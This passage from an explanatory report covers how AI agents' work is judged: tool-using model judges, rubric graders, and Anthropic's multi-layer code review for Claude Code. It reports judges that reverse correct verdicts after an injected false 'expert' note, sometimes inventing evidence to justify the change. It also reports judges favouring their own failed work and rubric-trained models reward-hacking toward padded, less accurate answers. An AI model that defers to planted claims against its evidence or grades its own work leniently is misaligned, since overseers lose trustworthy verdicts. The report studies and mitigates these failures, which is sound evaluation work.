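The judges made many of their errors on desktop tasks because they could not see the relevant information. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that files, database records and the state of a program's windows are often missing from the text a judge receives. An agent judge can check them directly.

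Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much tools help model judges in *AJ-Bench* by having the same models judge the same runs with and without them. The benchmark has 516 runs on 155 tasks, covering web research, files, databases and office documents. For the file, database and office tasks, the researchers replayed the agent's actions so that the judge could inspect the final state. They also reviewed the office runs by hand, because the existing scripts had missed some details and might have mislabelled the runs.

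The score is F1, which combines the share of accepted work that deserved acceptance with the share of good work that the judge accepted. On a scale from 0 to 100, access to tools raised GPT-5 mini's score from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. The average gain was 13 points, but gains varied widely between kinds of work.

| Work under review | Gain for GPT-5 mini | Gain for DeepSeek-V3.2 |
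|---|---|---|
| Presentations | 31.2 | 24.8 |
| Text documents | 23.8 | 8.9 |
| Spreadsheets | 17.5 | 9.6 |
| Research on one question in depth | 7.3 | 19.2 |
| Research across many sources | 5.1 | 8.8 |
| File management | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Postgres databases | 1.8 | 6.4 |

The gains were largest for presentations and smallest for databases, probably because a database agent's transcript already contains its commands and their results, whereas a list of mouse clicks shows little about how a slide turned out. A developer could use the same reasoning to decide whether an agent judge is worth its extra cost.

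Tools did not fully make up for a weaker model. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, more than GPT-5 mini scored with them. Allowing the judge more turns to inspect the work helped, but more reasoning did not always help. GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 with low reasoning, 76.0 with medium and 73.8 with high.

### A false note from an expert

A judge that has seen the right evidence can still give the wrong verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four agent judges on about 980 runs each, taken from three parts of *AJ-Bench*, from SWE-bench Verified and from Terminal-Bench 2.0. Every judge could read the full transcript and either run code and inspect files or databases or, on research tasks, search the web.

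Each judge evaluated every run three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the process with one added sentence claiming, without evidence, that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite conclusion. The table below counts a verdict as correct if it matches the benchmark's own result.

| Judge | Accuracy without a note | Correct verdicts that the note reversed | Accuracy if a note contradicts only correct verdicts | Accuracy if a note contradicts every verdict |
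|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 66.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 50.5% | 62.8% |

Even without a note, these judges disagreed with the benchmark on about a quarter of the runs. The benchmark may be wrong in some of those cases, since half of the runs came from SWE-bench Verified, whose tests sometimes reject correct patches. Benchmark errors are less likely to explain the note's effect, because the work and the benchmark's result were the same with and without the note.

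Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without a note and the least accurate when the note contradicted only its correct verdicts. Sonnet 4.6 was swayed least by the note, but it had also been the agent in the runs from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, and Brown and colleagues suspect that it favoured its own work. On the AJ-Bench runs, which came from other models, the note led Sonnet 4.6 to reverse 21% of its correct verdicts and Opus 4.7 to reverse 40%.

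The rates also varied by type of work, from 3% for Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified to 77% for Qwen on database tasks (36 of only 47 verdicts). Brown and colleagues suggest that judges resist better when an executable test can settle the matter, but they did not measure this directly.

In one database job, the agent had to move 200 customer records into an existing table. When given no note about the outcome, Sonnet 4.6 counted the rows, checked the required values, compared some records with the source and passed the work. When a note said that the agent had definitely failed, it made much the same checks and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but gave the verdict "no", explaining, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

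Three people independently classified 97 of the reversals. By majority vote, they found that in 73% the judge had reached the right conclusion and then given way to the note. In 18%, it had investigated less thoroughly than before, and in 9%, it had invented evidence or a requirement to justify the change. The two Claude models reversed slightly more often in longer investigations.

### What makes a note persuasive

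To find out which features of a note matter, Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 failed runs and a list of seven or nine possible kinds of error, and asked which were present. They then added notes with different wording and measured how many extra errors the judge marked, as a share of those it had left unmarked without a note.

A note stating that the errors were present made the judge mark 46% to 65% of the remaining ones, while asking it to check for the same errors made it mark 22% to 24%. A claim by a domain expert had about twice the effect of one by an earlier model judge (80% against 38%), and the word "definitely" had almost three times the effect of "possibly". A note had more effect in the judge's standing instructions than inside the transcript (77% against 43%).

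Notes with a false claim of failure generally led judges to reverse more correct verdicts than notes with a false claim of success, but the opposite was true on SWE-bench Verified. A false note can therefore lead a judge to reject successful work or accept failed work, and a developer cannot assume that a biased judge will err toward rejecting work.

Remarks like the false expert review can reach a judge by accident, for example if an earlier reviewer left a comment or a cheaper model has already labelled the run. Even a note from someone who admitted to only skimming the work, and who thought it "might not" be complete, reversed 11% of correct verdicts on average across the judges and types of work.

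The researchers tried several remedies on Sonnet 4.6. The most effective was an extra line in its instructions, warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable and telling it to decide from the evidence. With this line, the note reversed 5% of correct verdicts instead of 18%, averaged across the types of work. Requiring the judge to cite evidence for each requirement lowered the share only to 16%. These remedies may work less well in practice, because the researchers knew what kind of bias they had to prevent.

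When the earlier review is right, the warning reduces how many wrong verdicts get corrected. Sonnet 4.6 corrected 30% of its wrong verdicts after reading a note without the warning, but only 12% after reading one with it. Across all four judges, about a third of the corrections came from running a decisive check that the judge had previously skipped. In one case, the judge couldn't open a blocked web page and had assumed that the agent's claim about it was true. After reading the note, it found an archived copy and saw that the claim was false.

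A developer can try to keep that benefit by giving the judge the earlier reviewer's question without the verdict. For example, "Check that the archived page lists this film" directs the judge to the page, and in the wording experiment a request to check swayed the judge far less than a statement of fact. For the 200 customer records, a script that counts the rows and compares their values would give the same answer regardless of the note.

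## Rubrics written in advance and graded by a model

A script can check those 200 records because a developer can state the requirement as counts and values. When that isn't possible, the developer can still write the criteria in plain language before the work starts and have a model judge the finished work against each one.

### Outcomes in Claude Managed Agents

Claude Managed Agents is a service in which Anthropic runs agents on its own computers for other companies. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* explains how the service's Outcomes feature works.

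1. The developer sends a description of the job and a rubric.
2. The agent works until it has a draft.
3. The harness starts a grader with its own context window, the text that a model has before it when it answers. The grader gets the rubric and the draft, but none of the agent's reasoning.
4. The grader rules on each criterion separately and explains what failed.
5. If everything passes, the run ends as "satisfied". If not, the harness sends the explanation to the agent, which revises the draft, and a new grader checks the whole draft again.
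6. The loop ends after three rounds by default. The developer can allow up to 20.

A run that reaches the limit ends with a separate status, so unfinished work doesn't look finished. A run ends as "failed" if the rubric doesn't fit the job, for example if it has criteria for a file that the description doesn't require.

The Outcomes grader can open the draft with the agent's tools. It doesn't see the conversation, so a confident closing message from the agent can't affect its grade. The evaluator behind /goal in Claude Code, by contrast, reads the conversation and can't open files.

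Anthropic reports that task success was up to 10 points higher than with ordinary prompting, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. *Claude Managed Agents*, the post that launched the service, attributes this gain to Managed Agents as a whole, based on internal tests of producing structured files. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) attributes it to Outcomes and also reports gains of 8.4% on Word documents and 10.1% on PowerPoint presentations. Osmani credits the separate grader for the improvement.

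None of these posts gives the success rates themselves, the number of tasks, or how Anthropic decided that a task had succeeded. "Up to" describes the best result, and the average may be much lower. An agent with a grader also gets extra attempts, so part of the gain may come from revising. To find out how much the rubric contributes, Anthropic would need to compare an agent that has one with an agent that revises equally often without one.

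### Twelve criteria for a company valuation

Anthropic's sample rubric is for a discounted cash flow model, a spreadsheet that estimates a company's worth from the cash it will produce. Cash that arrives in t years is worth less today:

value today = cash / (1 + r)ᵗ

The discount rate, r, is roughly the return that investors demand. Such a model forecasts a few years in detail and covers all later years with a terminal value, which can assume that cash grows at a constant rate g for ever:

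terminal value = last year's cash × (1 + g) / (r − g)

If last year's cash is $100 million and the discount rate is 8%, the terminal value is $1.7 billion at 2% growth and $2.6 billion at 4%. One doubtful assumption can change the result more than careful work on the other inputs.

The rubric has twelve criteria, which leave very different amounts to judgement. Six of them show the range.

| Criterion | What a program could check | What is left to judge |
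|---|---|---|
| Uses revenue from the last five fiscal years | Five yearly figures match the company's accounts | Whether the forecast makes real use of them |
| Forecasts at least five years | The number of years | Nothing |
| Growth assumptions are "explicitly stated and reasonable" | Each forecast year has a stated rate | Whether the rates are reasonable |
| Margins follow past trends, or the model justifies the difference | The size of the difference, once somebody sets a tolerance | Whether the justification is good |
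| Terminal growth is no higher than long-term GDP growth | One number is no larger than another | Which GDP forecast to use |
| Includes a sensitivity analysis | The table exists and its values are correct | Whether it covers a useful range |

Applying the GDP criterion takes judgment as well as arithmetic, because the result depends on which growth rate is used. An economy might grow by 2% a year after inflation and 4% before it, and in the example above the choice between these rates makes a difference of $900 million. The rubric's author could settle this in advance by naming the forecast to use.

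The growth criterion joins a fact to an opinion. A developer could split it into four:

- The spreadsheet states a growth rate for every forecast year.
- Each year's revenue follows from that rate.
- Any rate above the company's highest in the last five fiscal years has a written reason.
- The reason supports the rate.

Suppose revenue has grown by 3% to 7% a year, and the agent forecasts growth of 6%, 6%, 5%, 5% and 12%. A program can settle the first three criteria, and the judge only has to read the reason given for the 12%. Under the original wording, the judge would have to look for the rates and judge all five. But if the company once grew by 40% because of a merger, the narrower version would require no reason for a forecast of 35%.

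Splitting criteria also prevents a common grading error. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer medical and scientific questions, using a grader's rubric scores as the reward. They collected 53,447 cases in which the grader credited a criterion and three stronger models all rejected it. In the largest group, 32.9% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer lacked one, although the grader's instructions required every part to hold.

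*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) recommends limiting each criterion to one aspect and splitting most criteria that contain "and". It also recommends putting the answer in the criterion. A grader can then check "mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa" without already knowing the answer. But splitting adds criteria, and where every criterion must pass, each extra one is another chance to wrongly reject the work, as with the desktop checklists.

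In some subjects, there is little that a program can check. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model try to match 75 criteria for news summaries, medical conversations and chat to four simple programs, such as one that detects repeated phrases. The model found no match for any of the criteria.

### A grader that opens the sources

In *Outcomes*, Nowicki and Bhat (2026) give a worked example in which an agent writes a one-page brief on the economics of public fast chargers for electric cars. The brief must cover seven topics and cite at most six sources, with a word-for-word quotation from each. For every source, the grader opens the page, searches it for the quotation, and decides whether the quotation supports the claim. A program could do the first two steps, but the third requires reading.

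The rubric is more specific than the task. The task lists "demand charges", the fees power companies charge for a customer's peak use, and the rubric requires a figure in dollars per kilowatt or as a share of operating costs. The task also includes the economics of a named operator, for which the rubric requires a net profit or loss from the operator's most recent annual or quarterly report, cited to the official filing.

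The first draft failed on both points. It gave no number for demand charges and cited a news article for the losses of EVgo, a charging company. The second draft included the number and cited a document on the US regulator's website, but the grader identified the document as a press release that EVgo had filed there. The third draft cited the annual report and passed. The whole process took about 13 minutes. A grader given only the task's wording would probably have accepted the first draft.

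The final verdict was still too generous. The quotation given for EVgo's loss of $126.7 million is only a table heading with the dates and currency, and doesn't include the loss. The rubric told the grader to reject quotations that don't support their claims. EVgo's report was also out of date, because it covers 2024 and the run took place in May 2026. EVgo reports every quarter, so this can't have been its most recent report, but the grader didn't object to the date in any of its three passes.

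Nowicki and Bhat warn that a grader will approve everything by default. If a rubric item reads "check that the brief covers demand charges", the grader can skim the page, see a paragraph on the subject and pass it. They recommend wording that makes the grader produce evidence, such as the demand charge figure. They also advise telling the grader what to ignore, or it may keep sending work back over style.

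### A checklist written from the repository

A model can also write the rubric. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, describe a method from Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro. An agent (Claude Sonnet 4.5) reads a bug report, explores the project's code and writes a checklist. The items cover which files should change, whether the patch does what the report asks, whether it avoids shortcuts such as weakening tests, and whether the code should run properly. Each item has a weight w from 1 to 3. A judge (GPT-5) then reads a patch without running it and gives each item a verdict s of 1 or 0. The score is the weighted share of items that pass:

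S = Σ w·s / Σ w

The researchers tried the method on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Two models each made 16 attempts at every task, and the highest-scoring attempt became the answer. The table gives the share of tasks on which the chosen patch passed the official tests.

| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 39.6% | 22.6% |
| By similarity to the other attempts | 47.6% | 33.2% |
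| By tests that an agent wrote | 49.0% | 33.6% |
| By similarity to an agent's own patch | 49.6% | 35.0% |
| By a model that read only the report and the patch | 50.2% | 37.1% |
| By the rubric | 54.2% | 40.6% |
| By the official tests, the best possible result | 65.6% | 51.4% |

The rubric achieved 56% of the possible improvement over a random choice for the first model and 63% for the second. When the agent had to write the rubric from the bug report without the repository, the result fell by 1.4 points for the first model and 4.0 for the second. The smaller drop could be due to chance. Without the code, the agent wrote vague items, such as a requirement that the patch target the code paths that handle relational operators. With the code, it named the class and the method to add, which is easier to grade but penalises a correct repair made somewhere else.

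The scores had a ROC-AUC of 0.886 against the official tests, meaning a randomly chosen passing patch had an 88.6% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen failing one. Advani used the same measure for judges. The figure pools all the tasks, so it may partly reflect easy tasks on which most attempts pass and score well. For choosing between attempts at one task, only the ranking of those attempts matters.

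In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) measured that order with an adapted version of the method and patches from 15 other systems. The chance within a task averaged 0.826 across the 400 tasks that had both passing and failing patches. The order was perfect on 109 of these tasks and no better than guessing on 35.

Deciding whether a single patch is finished is harder than choosing the best of 16, because it requires a pass mark. Suppose a rubric has three essential items of weight 3 and a minor one of weight 1. A patch that fails one essential item still scores 7/10, which is the pass mark Raghavendra and colleagues use in part of their analysis. Outcomes avoids this by requiring every criterion to pass.

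Good work would fail under a higher pass mark. When Gerek and colleagues scored the human patches that the projects had merged, a quarter scored below 0.74. Yet 18% of the patches that failed the tests scored 0.84 or more.

Scores also varied more with the wording of the rubric than with repeated grading. When the judge graded the same patch repeatedly with one rubric, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.02. When the agent wrote a new rubric for the same task, the standard deviation was about four times as large. A team that compares patches should therefore score them all with the same rubric. This is also cheaper, because writing a rubric costs about 25 cents, while grading a patch with it costs half a cent.

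### Whether rubrics catch what tests miss

In *Agentic Rubrics* (2026), a summary for general readers, the Scale researchers write that when rubrics disagree with tests, "they're often right". On 100 tasks, they had GPT-5 sort the failed rubric items for patches that had passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubrics. GPT-5 judged the objection useful in 54% of cases, for example because the patch hid a symptom without removing its cause. It judged the other 46% redundant, too prescriptive or mistaken. GPT-5 had also graded the patches, and without human labels, 54% is weak evidence that the rubrics were right more often than wrong.

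Individual cases show more clearly that a rubric can find real faults. Matplotlib, a charting library, crashed when a user saved a figure with a small chart inside a larger one. One patch stopped the crash by reporting the small chart's size as zero, and it passed the tests. The rubric required the small chart to keep its size and position, so the patch failed those items. According to Raghavendra and colleagues, a figure saved with this patch would not leave proper room for the small chart.

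Gerek and colleagues describe a similar case in Django. A patch was supposed to stop a default sort order from affecting how the database groups results, but it also removed the effect of sort orders that programmers had explicitly requested. No official test covered this error, but the rubric did, and the patch scored 0.083. The verdict was right, though partly for bad reasons, because some of the other failed items required the original author's method.

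Rubrics can also compensate for tests that are too strict. The test for the Django date task requires exactly "0-0-0", and all 15 systems failed it, although nine of their patches met every item in the rubric.

A patch to the astronomy library Astropy scored 0.943 even though a badly indented line stopped the file from loading. A syntax check would have caught the error. In a Django task, four patches made exactly the same change, but three scored 0.76 and the fourth scored 0.24 because the judge's verdicts differed.

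These errors are a reason to use both kinds of check. *SWE Atlas* (2026) does so for agents that write tests. The harness runs the agent's tests twice: they must pass on working code and fail after the harness disables the code under test. A model then uses a rubric to check that the tests cover everything they should. The agent must pass all of these checks.

### Criteria that people read differently

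Models apply clear criteria about as well as people do. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, the best model scored 94.7 out of 100 for grading research reports, and another scored 89.4 for grading coding work, averaged over criteria that the work met and criteria that it didn't. Human annotators averaged 94.5 and 90.5. However, the researchers had first removed about 6% of the criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date given.

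Model judges agree with human experts less often when the criteria are vaguer. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found that the two agreed 78% to 84% of the time on which answer better addressed the requirements, but only 50% to 66% of the time on which had the clearer execution.

Having a model clarify a rubric's wording may not bring judges closer to human experts. In Han and Kim's experiment, five model judges from three companies applied rubrics, and a model then rewrote the clauses on which they disagreed most. On news summaries, the judges' agreement with one another rose from 0.58 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement, but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. The other two datasets showed no clear change in either measure. The new wording can lead judges to share a reading that still differs from the experts'.

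The developer therefore has to define the rubric's terms. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) reports that adding examples and context made model graders agree more with people, though the effect depended on the subject and the grader. Agreement was also higher when those people agreed with each other. If experienced analysts disagree about whether 12% growth is "reasonable", no grader can match all of them.

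### Criteria that nobody wrote

A spreadsheet could meet all twelve criteria in the valuation rubric and still add up the discounted cash flows incorrectly. The rubric requires stated assumptions, separate costs and a sensitivity table, but not a correct final value. A careful grader might notice the error, but it isn't required to check for one.

*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) reports a case from medical coding, where hospitals record diagnoses as standard codes. An answer gave the external cause of an injury as the main diagnosis, which the coding rules forbid. It still met all four criteria because the rubric required only that the code appear. The paper recommends also checking whether the whole answer is correct. This check is necessarily broad, so it brings back some of the vagueness that the separate criteria removed.

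Rubrics written by a model are more likely to omit criteria than rubrics written by people. In *RubricBench* (2026), the best method for generating rubrics recovered 53.8% of the criteria that people had written. One request asked for a program to "handle all cases", which was impossible. The human rubric required the answer to acknowledge that it was impossible. The model's rubric checked for particular software libraries instead, so an answer that falsely claimed to be complete passed.

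A rubric's omissions matter more when an agent works towards it. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model against rubrics with a strong grader, then had three leading models compare its medical answers with the original model's. These judges picked the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but the original's on 78.4% without it. On a scale of 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained about one point for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.9 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and very little penalised errors or padding. A few rounds of revision optimise for a rubric much less than training does, but an agent that receives only the failed criteria also has little reason to remove anything.

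### A grader from the worker's own family

In Outcomes, the grader runs on the same model as the agent. It has a separate context window, so it has no access to the agent's reasoning, but it may still misread a requirement as the agent did or favour the agent's style.

Precise criteria don't remove a judge's bias toward its own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program could check, such as whether a text contains no commas or whether code passes a certain test. They counted how often each judge marked a criterion as met when the work had failed it. Some judges were over 50% more likely to do this for their own work. If such a judge wrongly passed 10% of other models' failures, it would wrongly pass more than 15% of its own.

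The size of the bias varied widely. On the coding tests, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failed answers as those of unrelated models. But it judged 97% of all the tests correctly, so the ratio compares small error rates. On the simple writing instructions, only two of the 12 judges showed a statistically significant bias. Judges also tended to favour other models from their own family, so replacing a large Claude model with a small one may not reduce the bias.

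A majority vote among judges from five model families was at least as accurate as any single judge and less biased, though some bias remained. A program can check criteria such as whether a quotation appears on a page without this bias. The grader then has to judge only whether the quotation supports the claim.

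## How the Claude Code team reviews a diff for production risk

A rubric can list what a diff must do, but the risk of releasing it also depends on facts outside the diff. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a one-line change to one of the company's services that looked like the routine kind reviewers usually approve quickly, but would have stopped users from logging in. A similar mistake in a personal script would affect only the person who runs it.

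The number of users is only part of it. Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, gives the example of a side project that a dozen people will ever run, and thinks the right amount of review depends entirely on who is asking. A diff can also be harmless alone and break the program when combined with another engineer's change from the same afternoon. Then there is the damage a fault would do, and how quickly somebody could undo it. A rough formula puts these together:

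expected cost = chance of a fault × (cost per hour × hours until someone undoes it + damage nobody can undo)

Suppose the online shop has two diffs ready, each with a 2% chance of being faulty. The first changes the layout of the refund page. A fault would cost $200 an hour for the two hours it took to restore the old layout, so the expected cost is $8. The second deletes old payment records that another program may still need. Recovering them would cost $50,000, so the expected cost is $1,000. If a careful review costs $100 of an engineer's time and halves the chance of a fault, it reduces the expected cost by $4 for the first diff and $500 for the second.

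Both diffs could build, pass the type checker and pass every test, so those checks wouldn't distinguish them. A program could multiply the estimates, but somebody has to make them. The maintainers who refused benchmark patches were mostly judging the code itself, but a reviewer assessing production risk also has to judge the circumstances of its release.

### One change from laptop to users

Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describes how Anthropic reviews changes to Claude Code. Claude writes about 90% of the product's code, and people can no longer read all of it line by line. In Anthropic's main shared repository, which is separate from Claude Code's, daily changes rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author, without more incidents or reverts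 (changes the team later undoes).

| Step | What happens | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pull request | Claude runs the tests, the build and the linter | Scripted |
| Before the pull request | A second agent reads the diff in a fresh context | Model-judged |
| Required checks | Servers run the linter, type checker, tests on every platform, build and packaging | Scripted |
| Bug review | Several agents look for bugs, and others vote on each finding | Model-judged |
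| Security review | A separate pass looks for security faults | Model-judged |
| Blocking | The change can't merge while a finding is unresolved | Scripted, using the models' findings |
| Risk tier | A classifier asks for no, one or two human approvals | Model-judged |
| Approval | The required number of people approve the change | Human |
| Merge queue | All the checks run again on the latest main code with the change added | Scripted |
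| Staged release | Employees get the change first, then users in two stages | Scripted, though people have to notice faults |
| Rollback | The author and an engineer on call watch for trouble and undo the change if necessary | Human |

Suppose an engineer asks Claude to store a list of a project's files so that searches start faster. Before opening a pull request, Claude runs the tests and shows their output. Osmani would also want an end-to-end test that operates the running program as a user would, for example by creating a file and then searching for it.

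After the pull request opens, one of the bug-hunting agents finds that renaming a folder leaves the old name in the stored list. The agents can read the whole repository as well as the diff, and the pull request gives them the purpose of the change. The finding appears as a comment only if enough separate verifying agents confirm it. According to @IT, the process discards findings that are only about style or tidiness.

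Having several verifiers vote can reduce both missed bugs and false alarms. Suppose each verifier confirms a real bug 80% of the time and a false alarm 20% of the time. If three verifiers vote independently and two votes are enough to confirm a finding, about 90% of real bugs and 10% of false alarms are confirmed. If the three always agree, the figures stay at 80% and 20%.

The Claude Code team's verifiers vote on each finding after an agent reports it, so a bug that only one agent found can still reach the code's author. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) describes a cheaper arrangement, in which four reviewers each look for bugs and GitHub's Copilot publishes only those that enough of them reported. Copilot may therefore leave out a bug that only one reviewer spotted.

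### How many people must approve

The classifier reads the change and assigns one of three tiers, which @IT lists as follows.

| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind a switch | None, if the bug and security reviews pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as caching, the automatic updater and the system prompt | One |
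| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

The stored file list is a cache, so one person has to approve it. For changes in the low tier, a second classifier checks whether a person should review them anyway. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a developer's commentary on the process, paddo (2026) adds that certain files always need human review, including those for billing and the automated checks. An agent's approval never counts as human approval.

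The fixed list of files is valuable because a script can enforce it, whatever tier the classifier assigns to the diff. If the classifier puts a dangerous change in the low tier and the second classifier agrees, the change can merge without a person reading it. A tier that is too high, by contrast, wastes some of an engineer's time.

Other companies sort changes in a similar way. Vercel, which hosts websites, has a Gemini model label each pull request high or low risk. Changes to payments, authentication or infrastructure count as high risk. Vercel reports that 58% of pull requests in its largest repository merge without human review. The model has to quote lines from the diff as evidence for its label, which makes a bad label easier to dispute, but these quotes can't show that another program depends on a changed line.

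Before the file-list change is merged into the main code, the merge queue applies it to the latest version and reruns every check. If another engineer has renamed a function that the new code calls, the combined code won't build, even though each pull request passed separately. Reviewers reading either diff could easily miss this problem, but a build is enough to reveal it.

### A verdict that can block a merge

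A short script can use a model's review to block a merge. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for the version that customers can buy, describes a reviewer that marks each finding as important, a nit (a minor fault), or a bug that existed before the pull request. By default, the review ends with a neutral status that doesn't block the merge, but it also records a machine-readable count of each kind of finding. A customer can write a script that reads these counts and returns a failing exit code if there are any important findings.

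The gate is as strict as a failing test, but a model gives the verdict, and another run of the review may produce a different one.

Cate, a former engineering manager, wanted a similar gate that pull requests would have to pass before taking up a colleague's time. In *Attempting to reverse engineer code review* (2026), she calls code review "subjective work presented with the illusion of objectivity". An exit code can strengthen that illusion, because a developer sees the same red mark whether the cause is a type error or a model's opinion.

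The Claude Code team's own rule is stricter than counting important findings, because every finding blocks the merge until the author fixes the problem or closes the discussion with a reason. The second option lets the author get past a false alarm. For example, if the reviewer says that the file list goes out of date after a rename, the author might reply that the program rebuilds the list on every rename. A script can check only that the discussion is closed, not whether the reason is true.

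A review can also fail to run. If the customer's service crashes, times out or reaches its spending limit, Anthropic lets the merge go ahead, and there are no findings to count. A customer's gate should therefore require evidence that the review finished. Otherwise it could count a crash as zero bugs, much like a test command that reports success when it finds no tests.

A team can make part of the judgement before the work starts by writing down in a file which faults are serious. Anthropic's example of such a file reserves "important" for findings that would break behaviour, leak data or "block a rollback", which is a return to the old version of the program. A database migration, which changes how a database stores its records, can block a rollback if the old version can't read the new format. Under the rules in the example, the reviewer must treat that as important even if the new version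 works perfectly.

### Release in stages and rollback

The Claude Code team usually puts new behaviour behind a flag, a switch that turns it on or off without a new release. Anthropic's employees get it first, then users on the "latest" version, and later those on the "stable" version. If the stored file list causes trouble, the team can turn it off while someone fixes the problem.

The early stages of a release also serve as a check, but they seldom reveal rare faults, just as random inputs seldom do when testing a rewrite. If employees run 2,000 sessions before the wider release, a fault that affects one session in 1,000 has an 86% chance of appearing, while one that affects one session in 100,000 has only a 2% chance. Employees may also use different machines and settings from customers, and anyone who encounters a fault has to recognise and report it.

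Rollback can limit the harm from the remaining mistakes, even those no reviewer could have predicted, as long as the damage is reversible. Turning off the file list would restore the old search, but files deleted by a faulty clean-up command would still be gone after the command was turned off. A broken automatic updater is also difficult to deal with, because the repair may never reach the users who need it. Such changes should be checked more thoroughly before release.

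After an incident, the team asks which layer of checking should have caught the fault. It also follows the rule "You land it, you own it", so whoever merged a small or medium change usually fixes any problem it causes. In incident reviews, the team looks at the whole system and doesn't blame individuals.

### Twice the merges, with a smaller share reverted

Between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share the team reverted fell by more than 40%.

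A lower revert rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer reverts. If the team merged 1,000 pull requests and reverted 5% of them, it would have 50 reverts. If it then merged 2,000 and reverted 3%, a 40% lower rate, it would have 60. When merges double, the number of reverts falls only if the rate drops by more than half. The result is still good because the team delivered far more changes at a lower risk per change.

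It is unclear how much of this is due to review. The models that write the code also improved. In a conversation that Willison published in July, a member of the Claude Code team called the new Fable model "a totally different step change improvement". Fewer faults in the first drafts would lower the revert rate even if the reviewers hadn't changed. The team was also changing its tests and instructions. When reviewers keep reporting the same problem, engineers add a linter rule or rewrite Claude's instructions to prevent it.

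The mix of work may also have changed. If agents made it easy to fix small documentation errors, those pull requests would raise the total number of pull requests and seldom need reverting. The revert count also excludes bad changes that engineers handle by turning off a flag or merging a quick fix.

Anthropic could isolate the effect of review by running the reviewer on every pull request, hiding its findings on a random selection of low-risk ones, and comparing how often those cause problems with how often the other low-risk ones do. Before-and-after figures for one team can't isolate that effect. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) uses the same figures to promote its review products, though it describes Claude's review as "one layer of a broader process".

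### What "marked incorrect" can miss

When Anthropic launched Code Review for customers in March 2026, it published figures from its own use. The share of its pull requests with substantive review comments had risen from 16% to 54%. The reviewer found problems in 84% of pull requests that changed more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 problems each. It found problems in 31% of those that changed fewer than 50 lines, with an average of 0.5. A review took about 20 minutes and usually cost $15 to $25.

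Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, which suggests that the reviewer raised few obvious false alarms. But as with the judge of the customer-service runs, the figure covers only what the reviewer flagged. A reviewer that found ten of 100 bugs and reported nothing else would have a rate of 0% despite missing 90 bugs.

The measure also depends on how often engineers mark findings. If they gave a verdict on only 5% of findings, and a fifth of those verdicts were "incorrect", the published figure would be 1%, though the true error rate might be closer to 20%. Engineers may also accept a finding that is wrong, or agree with one that is correct but too minor to matter.

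A cautious reviewer will tend to have a low error rate. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) explains that Claude Code's review command shows only its highest-confidence findings at the lowest effort setting and adds less certain ones at higher settings. A higher setting could therefore catch more bugs but also raise the error rate.

Figures for other reviewers vary widely. In GitHub's tests, three-quarters of the comments from its most precise setting pointed to real issues. GitHub counted the comments that were right, while Anthropic counted those that somebody had called wrong, so the figures don't show that Anthropic's reviewer is better.

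The Claude Code team now keeps more detailed records, sorting people's responses to findings into four groups: they fixed the problem, called the finding wrong, said the behaviour was intended, or decided it didn't matter. To look for missed bugs, the team has collected pull requests that caused incidents or that it had to revert. Engineers who know the code confirmed each bug and its location. The reviewer runs on this collection every day, and the team measures the effect of any change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model.

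That is a much better test of false acceptance. It still covers only the bugs that somebody discovered, and the reviewer could improve on these cases without improving on new ones. Adding each new incident to the collection would help with both problems.

### Fifty rounds in one night

One pull request for an internal command-line tool went through more than 50 rounds of review and repair overnight. The team checked the age of the lines the reviewer kept flagging and found that about 59% had been there since the first review, so the reviewer was finding a few more of the old bugs each time.

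This can happen with no carelessness on the author's side. Suppose a diff starts with 20 bugs, each review finds 30% of those that remain, and the agent repairs every one correctly. The average number left after k rounds is:

20 × 0.7ᵏ

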